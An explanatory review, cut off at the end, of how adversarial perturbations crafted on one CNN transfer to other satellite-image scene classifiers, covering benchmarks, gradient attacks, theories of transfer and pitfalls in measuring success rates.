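# Transferability of adversarial examples between CNNs in remote sensing scene classification

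## Scene classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the transfer setting

Remote sensing scene classification assigns one label, such as "harbor" or "dense residential", to a whole satellite or aerial image. The leading methods use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn layers of image filters from labelled examples. Someone who can alter the image file can often make these networks output a wrong label by changing pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

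Some adversarial examples made on one network also fool a second network with a different design and weights. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker who has no access to a classifier create adversarial examples for it on another one. The attacker computes the change to the image on a surrogate model, and the victim model is the unseen network that later receives the changed image. Many papers call the victim the "target model", which can be confused with a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

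### One label for a whole image

Older methods of interpreting overhead images labelled each pixel, or each patch of similar pixels, separately. *AID* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2016) explains that this became impractical as images grew sharper, because a single pixel then shows a bit of roof or tarmac and reveals little about how people use the land. Scene classification uses the arrangement of the whole image. *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (Cheng, Han and Lu, 2017) gives the example of a freeway and a runway, which pixel-level methods cannot reliably tell apart.

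Three public benchmarks of ordinary colour images matter most here.

| Benchmark | Classes | Images | Images per class | Size in pixels | Ground covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced (UCM) | 21 | 2,100 | 100 | 256×256 | 0.3 m |
| AID | 30 | 10,000 | 220–420 | 600×600 | about 8 m to 0.5 m |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 45 | 31,500 | 700 | 256×256 | about 30 m to 0.2 m |

UCM consists of aerial photographs of US urban regions from the United States Geological Survey. At 0.3 m per pixel, one image spans about 77 m of ground. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes a copy in which 44 images are not exactly 256×256. The images in AID and NWPU-RESISC45 come from Google Earth and cover many countries, seasons and scales. An AID image may span from 300 m to nearly 5 km. A few NWPU-RESISC45 classes, such as island and mountain, have a coarser resolution than the range in the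 table.

When Cheng and Han's group built NWPU-RESISC45, the best CNN features already scored almost 100% on UCM, which left little room to measure further gains in accuracy. The larger datasets are harder partly because their makers added classes that resemble each other, such as circular and rectangular farmland, or bare land and desert. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) describes NWPU-RESISC45 as a widely used benchmark.

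*Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) notes that AID has no official training and test split. Each research group therefore draws its own, which makes small differences between papers hard to interpret. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) trained on a random half of UCM and a random half of AID, which left 1,050 and 5,000 test images. A single UCM test image therefore changes accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

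### The networks

A CNN passes the image through a series of layers. Convolutional layers slide small filters across it, and pooling layers summarise neighbouring values so that a slight shift of the image affects the output less. In many designs, fully connected layers at the end combine the resulting features into a score for each class. The first layers mostly respond to edges, lines and corners, and deeper layers combine these into structures and objects. Six families of CNN appear repeatedly in the transfer experiments.

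**AlexNet** won the 2012 ImageNet competition for classifying everyday photographs. It is shallow by later standards, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

**VGG** networks are deeper than AlexNet but very regular, using only small 3×3 filters. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. As in AlexNet, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

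**Inception** networks apply filters of several sizes in parallel and join the results, so one layer captures detail at more than one scale. The first, GoogLeNet, has 22 layers but one-twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Papers on adversarial attacks mostly use a later version, Inception-v3.

**ResNet** adds a shortcut around each block of layers, so the block's output is its input plus a correction that the layers compute. This keeps very deep networks trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet18 or ResNet101 is the network's number of layers.

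**DenseNet** takes the shortcut idea further. Within a block, every layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers, stacked together and not summed.

**RegNet** came from a search over a large population of possible designs. Its blocks resemble ResNet's, but a simple rule sets how their width grows with depth. The suffix in each model's name gives the amount of computation per image. RegNetX-400MF needs about 400 million multiply-add operations, and RegNetX-16GF needs about 16 billion.

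All six do well on clean images. The accuracies below are the ones Xu and Ghamisi measured on their two test halves.

| Network | UCM, clean accuracy (%) | AID, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.28 | 89.74 |
| VGG16 | 93.04 | 90.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.28 | 92.98 |
| ResNet18 | 95.90 | 94.76 |
| DenseNet121 | 97.04 | 95.50 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 94.57 | 94.38 |

The errors in this table matter later because a raw success rate, which includes all misclassified test images, counts them as successful attacks. A conditional success rate excludes them by considering only images the victim classified correctly before the attack.

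Few groups train scene-classification CNNs on overhead images alone. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which large networks trained from scratch on UCM did worse than networks trained on ImageNet and used without further training. They attribute this to fitting millions of parameters to a couple of thousand images. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which starts from ImageNet weights and continues training on the overhead images. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on a fifth of NWPU-RESISC45, the accuracy they got from its features rose from 79.79% to 90.36%. An attacker and a defender who both follow this practice therefore start with networks already trained on ImageNet.

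### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a correctly classified image, *y* its true label and *r* the perturbation, meaning the changes to the pixel values. An untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x* + *r*) differs from *y*, and a targeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x* + *r*) equals one chosen wrong label. The perturbation must also be small. It is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change on the 0–255 scale.

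The first published method searched for the smallest *r* that produced a chosen label, which takes a slow optimisation for every image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the search with one step:

$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

Here *J* is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label, and θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker changes the image to increase *J* and leaves θ fixed, whereas training adjusts θ to reduce *J*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, showing whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1 or −1), so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. The clip function then keeps the results within the valid range of pixel values. The method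 needs so little computation that developers also use it for adversarial training, a defence that adds such images to the training data.

FGSM trusts a gradient measured at the original image, and that gradient may be misleading once the image has moved. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1}_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}_{adv}, y))\big)$$

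The superscript *t* counts the steps, α is the step size, and the process starts from the clean image. In Xu and Ghamisi's printed formula, the clip only keeps pixel values valid, so the number of steps times α limits the total change. Many implementations clip a second time to keep every pixel within ε of its original value.

The momentum version adds a memory *g* of earlier gradients, which starts at zero:

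$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}_{adv}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}_{adv}, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1}_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dividing by it gives the gradients of different steps the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over from one step to the next. Xu and Ghamisi use no decay (μ = 1) and divide *g* by its largest absolute entry instead of taking its sign.

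A single pixel can illustrate the difference. Suppose its red value is 120 and the attack takes two steps with a step size α of 4. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 colour values, so after the division the gradient entries average about 5 millionths in absolute value. Suppose the entry for this red value is +6 millionths at the first step. By the second step, the rest of the image has also changed, and the entry is −2 millionths.

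- I-FGSM uses only the current sign. The value goes from 120 to 124 and back to 120, and two steps have achieved nothing at this pixel.
- With momentum and μ = 1, the memory is 6 after the first step and 6 − 2 = 4 after the second. It is still positive, so the value goes from 120 to 124 to 128.
- Xu and Ghamisi's variant depends on the other pixels as well. If the largest entry of *g* anywhere in the image is 60 millionths at the first step and 80 at the second, and the two gradients are as before, the pixel moves by 4 × 6/60 = 0.4 and then by 4 × 4/80 = 0.2, ending at 120.6.

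Single-step FGSM with ε = 8 would also have reached 128, but using only the first gradient. Momentum lets the attacker recompute the gradient without one weak reversal cancelling an earlier, stronger signal. In the last variant most pixels move much less than α, so attacks reported in two papers as using "momentum" and the same step size may change the image by quite different amounts.

### What the attacker knows

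All these formulas need the gradient of a network's loss, which the attacker can compute only with the network's weights. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, sort attacks by the attacker's access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim network's structure, weights and gradients; in a grey-box attack, the attacker has some of this information. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of it and must find a substitute for the gradient.

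One substitute is to query the victim repeatedly, changing the image a little each time and observing the output. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically or simply keep the changes that help the attack. Xu and Ghamisi object that the victim may be complex and the estimate poor, so a high success rate can require a very large number of queries. The victim must also accept queries from outsiders.

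A transfer attack doesn't require access to the victim model's outputs. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate model and sends the resulting image to the victim. This suits an agency's or company's internal image-analysis system, which takes in satellite images and shows its labels only to staff, so an outsider can see neither its weights nor its outputs. However, the attacker can't tell from this procedure whether the image fooled the victim.

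The transfer setting still makes two assumptions about the attacker. First, experiments usually give the attacker more information than a real operator would. Xu and Ghamisi trained their surrogate models on the same half of the data as the victims, so their attacker lacks the victim's weights but has its training images and list of classes. Second, the attacker must be able to change the image file after the sensor has recorded it. Mei and colleagues class such attacks as digital, and warn that faint perturbations spread over a whole image lose their effect in the physical world because a camera cannot pick them up. An attacker who can only change the scene itself, for example by painting a roof or laying out a tarpaulin, needs a different kind of attack.

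### The first experiments, 2018 to 2021

*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) is the earliest study of adversarial attacks on visible-light satellite images. Czaja and colleagues argued that nobody could physically alter a scene several kilometres wide in a subtle way, so they designed opaque square patches, 30 to 50 m on a side, and pasted them digitally into the centre of the image. The images came from Functional Map of the World, a dataset of repeated satellite photographs of the same places. The attack on the classifier, a version of DenseNet, was white-box and targeted, with four possible target labels such as "hospital" and "crop field".

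Czaja and colleagues tested whether an adversarial patch still worked when the season, light and viewing angle changed. The network had classified every image correctly beforehand. A 30 m patch designed on the first photograph of a place produced the chosen label in 11.9% of images and any wrong label in 38.1%. For a 50 m patch designed on four photographs, the rates were 53.1% and 67.3%. The experiment used only one network, so it could not test whether the patches transferred to other classifiers.

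Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, widened the range of networks tested. They trained eight networks on each of six datasets, some optical and some radar, and ran four attack algorithms on all 48 combinations of network and dataset. Fooling rates exceeded 98% throughout. Xu and Ghamisi count this among the white-box studies, so the rates show how easily a network fails when the attacker has its gradients, not how well adversarial examples transfer to other networks. More relevant to transfer is the finding that adversarial examples from one class tended to be misclassified into the same few classes, whichever network and attack algorithm produced them. One possible explanation is that different networks confuse the same kinds of scene.

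Xu, Du and Zhang (2021), in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, tested their adversarial images on other networks, and the attacks transferred poorly. According to Xu and Ghamisi, examples made on AlexNet were highly effective against AlexNet itself, but networks such as ResNet and DenseNet strongly resisted them.

All three results are now dated, and the last was called into question within a year, when Xu and Ghamisi ran the same pairing on AID. Single-step FGSM on AlexNet transferred weakly: ResNet18 misclassified 19.40% of the perturbed images and DenseNet121 14.78%, against 5.24% and 4.50% of the clean ones. Five steps of I-FGSM on the same surrogate raised these error rates to 54.34% and 45.80%. Some of that gain may come from a larger perturbation rather than a better-aimed one, since the printed formulas allow five steps of size 1 to move a pixel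 five times as far as one step does. Even so, about half of the images now fooled networks that had seemed safe from attacks made on AlexNet, though neither attack was designed to transfer.

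## Why a perturbation made on one network fools another

A perturbation computed from AlexNet's gradient can fool ResNet18, even though that gradient contains no information about ResNet18's weights. The usual explanation starts from how the victim model's loss responds to a small change in the image. That alone does not show why two separately trained networks would respond alike, and researchers have looked for reasons in the networks, the training data and the attack itself.

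### How much loss a transferred perturbation adds

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate model's loss at an image, and $g_v$ the gradient of the victim model's loss at the same image. Over a short enough distance the victim's loss behaves like a straight line, so a perturbation δ changes it by about

$$J_v(x+\delta) - J_v(x) \approx \delta \cdot g_v$$

The dot product multiplies the change in each colour value by the victim's gradient for that value, then adds up the results. FGSM sets δ = ε·sign($g_s$), which gives

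$$\Delta J_v \approx \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{v,i} \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_{v,i}|$$

Perturbing a colour value raises the victim's loss where the two networks' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. A white-box attack on the victim matches the sign of the victim's gradient at every colour value, so it reaches the limit on the right-hand side.

For example, suppose an image has only three values, on a scale from 0 to 1, with surrogate gradient $g_s$ = (3, −1, 0.5), victim gradient $g_v$ = (2, −0.5, −1) and ε = 0.1. FGSM on the surrogate produces δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This raises the victim's loss by 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.15, whereas a white-box attack would raise it by 0.1 × (2 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.35. The transferred perturbation therefore has 43% of the white-box effect. The shortfall comes entirely from the third value, where the surrogate's gradient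 has the opposite sign to the victim's. The surrogate's gradient is also weakest there, but FGSM moves every value by the same amount.

A related attack, the fast gradient method, moves the image a fixed straight-line distance along the gradient itself. With a distance of 0.1, the victim's loss in this example rises by 0.187 out of a possible 0.229, or 82%. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, the usual measure of gradient alignment. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

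To first order, transfer depends on the size of the victim's gradient and how closely it aligns with the surrogate's. The size of the surrogate's gradient has no effect, since doubling $g_s$ leaves δ unchanged. Whether the added loss changes the label also depends on how confidently the victim classified the clean image.

### Tests of the first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived these two factors and added a third, the surrogate's complexity, meaning how freely it can fit its training data. Regularisation, such as penalising large weights, reduces complexity. A complex model has a bumpy loss surface that changes noticeably when the model is retrained on a fresh sample of the same data, so an attack may climb a bump that exists only in that surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measure this variability as the variance of the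 surrogate's loss at a given point across different training samples.

They tested the explanation on images of handwritten eights and nines. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the victim on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, so the attacker used none of the victim's training data. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version.

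- **Victim's vulnerability.** Within each type of model that has gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better.
- **Surrogate's complexity.** Strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when the attacker trained them on only a fifth of the surrogate data.
- **Gradient alignment.** The higher the cosine between two models' gradients, the closer the victim's error under transfer came to its error under a white-box attack.

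All three patterns were statistically significant and held again in a test on Android malware. Regularisation therefore makes a model a better surrogate for crafting attacks and also makes it harder to fool.

Adversarial examples can transfer to some kinds of model without gradient alignment. Random forests have no gradient, yet examples made on other models easily fooled them on the digit images. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated eights from nines by whether one pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

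These were two-class problems with small models, and complexity is comparable only between models of the same type, so the results can't show whether AlexNet or DenseNet121 makes the better surrogate for overhead images. Studies of deep networks offer some support, however. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes training a network so that its gradients are at right angles to those of a reference network, and reports that transfer fell as the gradients became less alike. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although such training may also change other properties of the network. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended networks, also cites work with mildly perturbed training images, which confirmed that smoothness and gradient similarity both affect transfer.

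### Nearly perpendicular gradients that still transfer

The result hardest to reconcile with the first-order account comes from large networks. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was 0.01 to 0.04, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the gradients were almost orthogonal (at right angles).

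The attacks still transferred, even though the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the victim network's gradient. With the fast gradient method and a root-mean-square change of about 23.5 per colour value (on the 0–255 scale), victim networks misclassified 75% to 93% of the images. Random noise of the same size fooled them on only 14% to 33%, so the direction of the perturbation clearly mattered.

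The number of dimensions partly explains this puzzle. These networks usually take images of 224×224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value, so cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 are several times larger than expected by chance. By the first-order formula, a perturbation of 23.5 with a cosine of 0.02 adds as much loss as a white-box perturbation of 0.47. Liu and colleagues fooled every surrogate with white-box perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6, but did not look for the smallest that would work. A small cosine combined with a large perturbation may therefore account for much of the transfer.

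The calculation is only rough because it extrapolates in a straight line, and Liu and colleagues saw the gradient's direction change dramatically as the perturbation grew. Their perturbations were also larger than those of FGSM with ε = 8, which cannot change the image by more than 8 in root mean square. Gradient alignment remains a plausible cause of transfer, but it is a poor predictor on its own. The result suggests looking at the wider region around the image.

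### Shared boundaries and adversarial subspaces

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, separated by decision boundaries. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that these boundaries alone determine transfer, since an example transfers exactly when the perturbation moves the image across one of the victim's boundaries. This is true almost by definition, and it is consistent with the first-order account because the gradient is a local guide to where the boundary lies. The empirical question is how close the two networks' boundaries are to each other.

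Liu and colleagues mapped the decision boundaries of five networks around one photograph of an anemone fish. They moved the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and recorded each network's label at every point. The borders of the correctly labelled region lined up well across the five networks, and the region was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A single slice through one image is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the comparison with random noise.

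In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each test image, they recorded how far it could move before a model changed its label, and how far apart two models' boundaries lay in the same direction. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary.

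For a pair of neural networks, an image moving in the adversarial direction crossed the surrogate's decision boundary after 1.64 units on average, and the victim's boundary was 0.32 units away from the surrogate's. This gap grew to 0.63 units when the victim had undergone adversarial training. The attack moved images by 5 units, far enough to cross both boundaries in either case. A perturbation just large enough to fool the surrogate could easily have fallen short of the victim's boundary. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to how their implementation handled multiple classes.

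Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many independent directions lead to a wrong label. The more there are, the more likely two models are to share some. A perturbation need not follow the gradient exactly. If it must keep at least a fraction α of the gradient's effect, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can qualify, rounded down, unless the image has fewer dimensions than that. With α = 0.2, there can be 25. In practice, they found the following averages per image.

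| Pair of MNIST networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Tramèr and colleagues call the space that the directions span an adversarial subspace, and a "random mixture" is a perturbation drawn from it. The convolutional networks shared far fewer directions than the fully connected ones. Scene classifiers are also convolutional, so the often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions, which comes from the fully connected networks, is a poor guide to them. But none of the networks tested resembles a deep network trained on overhead images.

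### Fragile patterns in the data

Networks might place their boundaries close together because they learn from the same data. In the best-known version of this idea, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse. For example, a faint texture might help separate bare land from desert across thousands of images, even though a shift of a few grey levels would remove it. If two networks both rely on this texture, an attacker who alters it will fool both, even if their designs differ.

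An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports the idea without using a surrogate. They shifted each handwritten test digit along the difference between the average three and the average seven, so the perturbation depended only on the data. It reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a CNN, which again shared the least with the other models.

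They then altered the dataset to remove the shared weakness. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel predicts the label by itself. A quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values together, learned to rely on it. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one had no effect on the other. Adversarial examples may therefore fail to transfer between two accurate but easily fooled models, because transfer also requires the models to depend on overlapping patterns.

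This explanation and the geometric one describe the same situation, since the position of a network's decision boundary depends on the patterns it has learned. Chen and colleagues found that different networks tended to make the same few errors on overhead images. This fits the explanation that networks share fragile patterns, but visual similarity between classes would also produce it.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

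Perturbations can transfer because networks share weaknesses. Researchers commonly explain why transfer often fails by comparing it to overfitting. A network can overfit by memorising details of its training images that do not recur in new ones. Similarly, an attack can exploit details of the surrogate's loss surface that other networks lack.

Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations, with a root mean square change of 1.2 to 1.6, fooled the surrogate on every image, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. In the slice through the anemone fish image, the region that VGG-16 labelled correctly contained a small hole where it gave a wrong label. No other network had a hole there, so an example in it would fool only VGG-16. However, these perturbations might have failed to transfer simply because they were too small to reach the other networks' boundaries.

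Comparing attacks of equal size avoids that problem. With perturbations of about 23 units, a 100-step optimisation fooled the surrogate on every image, while the single-step fast gradient method failed on 1% to 5%. But the optimised images transferred slightly worse. Averaged over all twenty pairs of different networks, victims correctly classified 20% of them and 18% of the single-step images. The difference is small for a test of only 100 images, and nearly all of it comes from the pairs with GoogLeNet as the surrogate.

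Attacking several networks at once made a much larger difference. When Liu and colleagues optimised a perturbation against four networks together and tested it on the fifth, the fifth classified at most 6% of the images correctly, even though the perturbations were smaller than before, at about 17 units. A flaw peculiar to one network doesn't help much against four, so the perturbation has to exploit weaknesses they share. This is the best evidence in these experiments that overfitting to a single surrogate limits transfer.

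### Flat minima over diverse surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison with training into a formal theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treating surrogate models as training examples and unseen victims as test examples. Their loss measures how badly the attack fails, so the attacker tries to minimize it. A minimum is flat if small changes to the adversarial image barely increase that loss. Another network's loss surface will be somewhat different, and an attack at a sharp minimum is more likely to fail there than one at a flat minimum.

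Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the average failure of an adversarial image across the victims. The limit is the sum of four quantities:

- the average failure on the surrogates at the worst point within a small distance of the adversarial image, which is low only if the image works and lies in a flat region;
- a multiple of the discrepancy between surrogates and victims, which compares them only on perturbed images that already fool the surrogates;
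- a constant that depends on how well an image must fool the surrogates to count in that comparison;
- a statistical allowance, which shrinks as the number of surrogates grows.

The theorem assumes that the attacker draws the surrogates independently from one distribution of models and that the victims come from another. It also assumes that a common set of parameters can describe every architecture involved. The limit holds with high probability over the choice of surrogates.

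Flatness has a smaller role in this theorem than the title suggests. It supports the step from the attacker's few surrogates to other models from the same distribution. The step to a different kind of victim depends on the discrepancy, which nobody can calculate without the victims, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the simplest version of the theorem, this step is just the observation that the gap for one image can't exceed the largest gap for any image that fools the surrogates. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so an adversarial image in a sharp minimum may still transfer.

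The attack based on this theory first finds, for each surrogate, the small change that most weakens the current adversarial image. It then updates the image using the gradient at that weakened point, which pushes the image towards regions where such changes have little effect. To reduce the discrepancy, Zheng and colleagues chose surrogates with different weaknesses: convolutional networks and transformer-like ones, each with and without adversarial training.

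They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the images from a 2017 adversarial attack competition. They report that it had significantly higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks, and that flatness and diversity each contributed. Both datasets contain everyday photographs, so the tests don't show how much either property helps on satellite scenes. The link to flatness is also less settled than the theorem might suggest, since *RobustBlack* describes the published results on it as conflicting.

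### Do CNNs share shallow features on overhead images?

Zheng and colleagues classify feature-level attacks as a different way of reducing failure on the surrogate, with no direct effect on the discrepancy between networks. Xu and Ghamisi, by contrast, designed theirs to address that discrepancy. They argue that shallow features preserve spatial detail and are similar across networks, whereas deeper features are more abstract. If so, a perturbation that disturbs shallow features in the surrogate should also disturb them in the victim.

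Xu and Ghamisi's direct evidence is a figure that places the outputs of the first pooling layer in AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 side by side. The feature maps look alike, with the layout of the scene still visible in each. But a visual comparison can't measure how similar they are, or show whether AlexNet is closer to ResNet18 than to DenseNet121. It also doesn't establish anything specific to overhead images. Xu and Ghamisi took the idea from earlier work on deep networks in general, and first layers that respond to edges and colours would produce similar maps for most kinds of picture.

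The other evidence is that Mixup-Attack, their attack on shallow features, fooled most of the networks they tested. This is expected if the claim is true, but the attack's loss also includes the surrogate's ordinary classification loss, and its updates use momentum, so its overall success doesn't show how much the shared features contributed.

Even identical shallow features would not guarantee that an ordinary attack transfers. Suppose two networks have exactly the same first layers. By the chain rule, their gradients are

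$$g_s = A^{\top} u_s, \qquad g_v = A^{\top} u_v$$

The matrix *A* describes how the shared features respond to the pixels. The vectors $u_s$ and $u_v$ describe how each network's loss responds to those features, and they depend on the later layers, which may differ completely. With two features, for example, the surrogate might rely only on the first, so that $u_s$ = (1, 0), and the victim only on the second, so that $u_v$ = (0, 1). An attack on the surrogate's output could then leave the victim's loss unchanged, while an attack that disturbs both features would at least reach the one the victim uses. This is a good reason to attack features directly, but it also means that attacks may transfer poorly even between networks with similar features.

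A stronger test would measure how similar each pair of networks is, using either their features or their gradients on the same overhead images, and check whether more similar pairs have higher transfer rates at a fixed perturbation budget. It would also need to account separately for how vulnerable each victim is, because an easily fooled victim can produce a high transfer rate even when the two networks are dissimilar.

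Mei and colleagues provide some evidence on that vulnerability, since their adversarial tests on AID were white-box. The ranking of networks by robustness changed with the attack. Two vision transformers, which use attention layers instead of convolutions, were the most robust against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that makes a wrong class score highest. Neither was among the five most robust against a ten-step gradient attack similar to I-FGSM. A victim's robustness to one attack therefore does not reliably predict its robustness to another, even before accounting for differences between surrogates.

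## How a transfer rate is measured and what distorts it

A transfer rate depends not only on the attack but also on how often the victim model misclassifies clean images, how much the attacker changed the pixel values, and which images the experimenter tested. In published work on scene classifiers, these effects are often as large as the differences between competing attacks.

### Raw and conditional success rates

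Let the test set contain *N* images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, let $x_i^{adv}$ be the perturbed version of each image, and let $f_v$ be the victim model. The raw success rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big]$$

where 𝟙[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The conditional success rate covers only the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack:

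$$C = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f_v(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i) = y_i\big]}$$

Xu and Ghamisi use the raw rate, dividing the number of misclassified images by the size of the test set. Peng, Zhou and Wu (2025) also use it in *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, where they introduce a feature-level attack called DMFAA and report its results on 13 networks. The conditional rate is closer to what most people mean by an attack. Mei and colleagues, for example, define an untargeted attack as one that starts from a correctly classified image.

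Both groups also printed each network's clean accuracy, which is enough to put limits on the conditional rate. Let *e* be the victim's error rate on clean images, and *k* the share of those errors that are still errors after the attack. Then

$$R = (1-e)\,C + e\,k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{R - e\,k}{1-e}$$

Neither paper gives *k*, but it is probably close to 1, because the attack pushes images away from their true labels. *C* is lowest when *k* = 1 and highest when *k* = 0.

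On AID, FGSM perturbations made on AlexNet have a raw success rate of 11.92% against DenseNet201, or 596 of 5,000 images. DenseNet201 already misclassifies 185 of the clean images (3.70%), so up to 31% of the counted successes were errors before the attack. If all 185 images remained misclassified under attack, the attack changed 411 of the 4,815 correct answers, a conditional rate of 8.5%.

The correction shrinks as the raw rate rises. With *k* = 1, the difference between the two rates is

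$$R - C = \frac{e\,(1-R)}{1-e}$$

which is 3.4 percentage points in the AlexNet example. Mixcut-Attack, a variant of Mixup-Attack, has a raw rate of 90.40% against the same victim when ResNet18 is the surrogate. Here the correction is only 0.4 points, so clean errors can't explain Xu and Ghamisi's highest rates.

Errors on clean images can, however, change which victim appears easier to fool. When DenseNet121 is the surrogate, FGSM has a raw rate of 20.20% against VGG16 and 19.56% against DenseNet201, but VGG16 misclassifies 10% of the clean images. With *k* = 1, the conditional rates are 11.3% for VGG16 and 16.5% for DenseNet201, so DenseNet201, which is closer to the surrogate in architecture, is clearly easier to fool.

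Raw rates are most misleading for the weakest classifiers. One of Peng and colleagues' victim models, a ResNet-50 from CLIP (a family of models trained on images and their captions), classified only 50.22% of clean NWPU-RESISC45 images correctly. PGD, a multi-step gradient attack similar to I-FGSM, has a raw rate of 68.00% against this model, but the conditional rate may be as low as 36%.

General benchmarks have the same problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared the raw rates of more than a hundred attacks on ImageNet photographs. I-FGSM and its momentum version scored 36.5% and 57.9% against VGG-16, but 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained network. Much of that 40% probably comes from images the network misclassifies even without an attack, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean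 images somewhat.

A drawback of the conditional rate is that each victim has a different set of eligible images. An experimenter can avoid this by using only images that every network classifies correctly, but that removes the harder scenes and probably lowers the rates. Another option is to count only adversarial images that fooled the surrogate. This shows whether successful attacks transfer, but it can make a weak attack look better than it is. FGSM fooled its surrogate, DenseNet121, on only 55% of the AID images, so nearly half of its attempts would be excluded.

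### Perturbations of unequal size

Xu and Ghamisi set both the perturbation limit ε and the step size α to 1, but their printed formulas do not enforce the limit. Five steps of an iterative attack can therefore move a pixel five times as far as single-step FGSM.

Wang and colleagues limited every attack to ε = 16 and gave the iterative attacks ten steps of 1.6. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM did worse than FGSM against all 12 victims. Xu and Ghamisi had earlier found that I-FGSM did better for every pair of networks on AID. A budget mismatch could explain the reversal, although the two experiments also differ in their images, networks and perturbation sizes.

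It is also unclear what a perturbation of "1" means in Xu and Ghamisi's experiments. Neither their paper nor the README of IARAI's *UAE-RS*, the accompanying code and dataset from their institute, gives the scale of the pixel values. There are three common choices:

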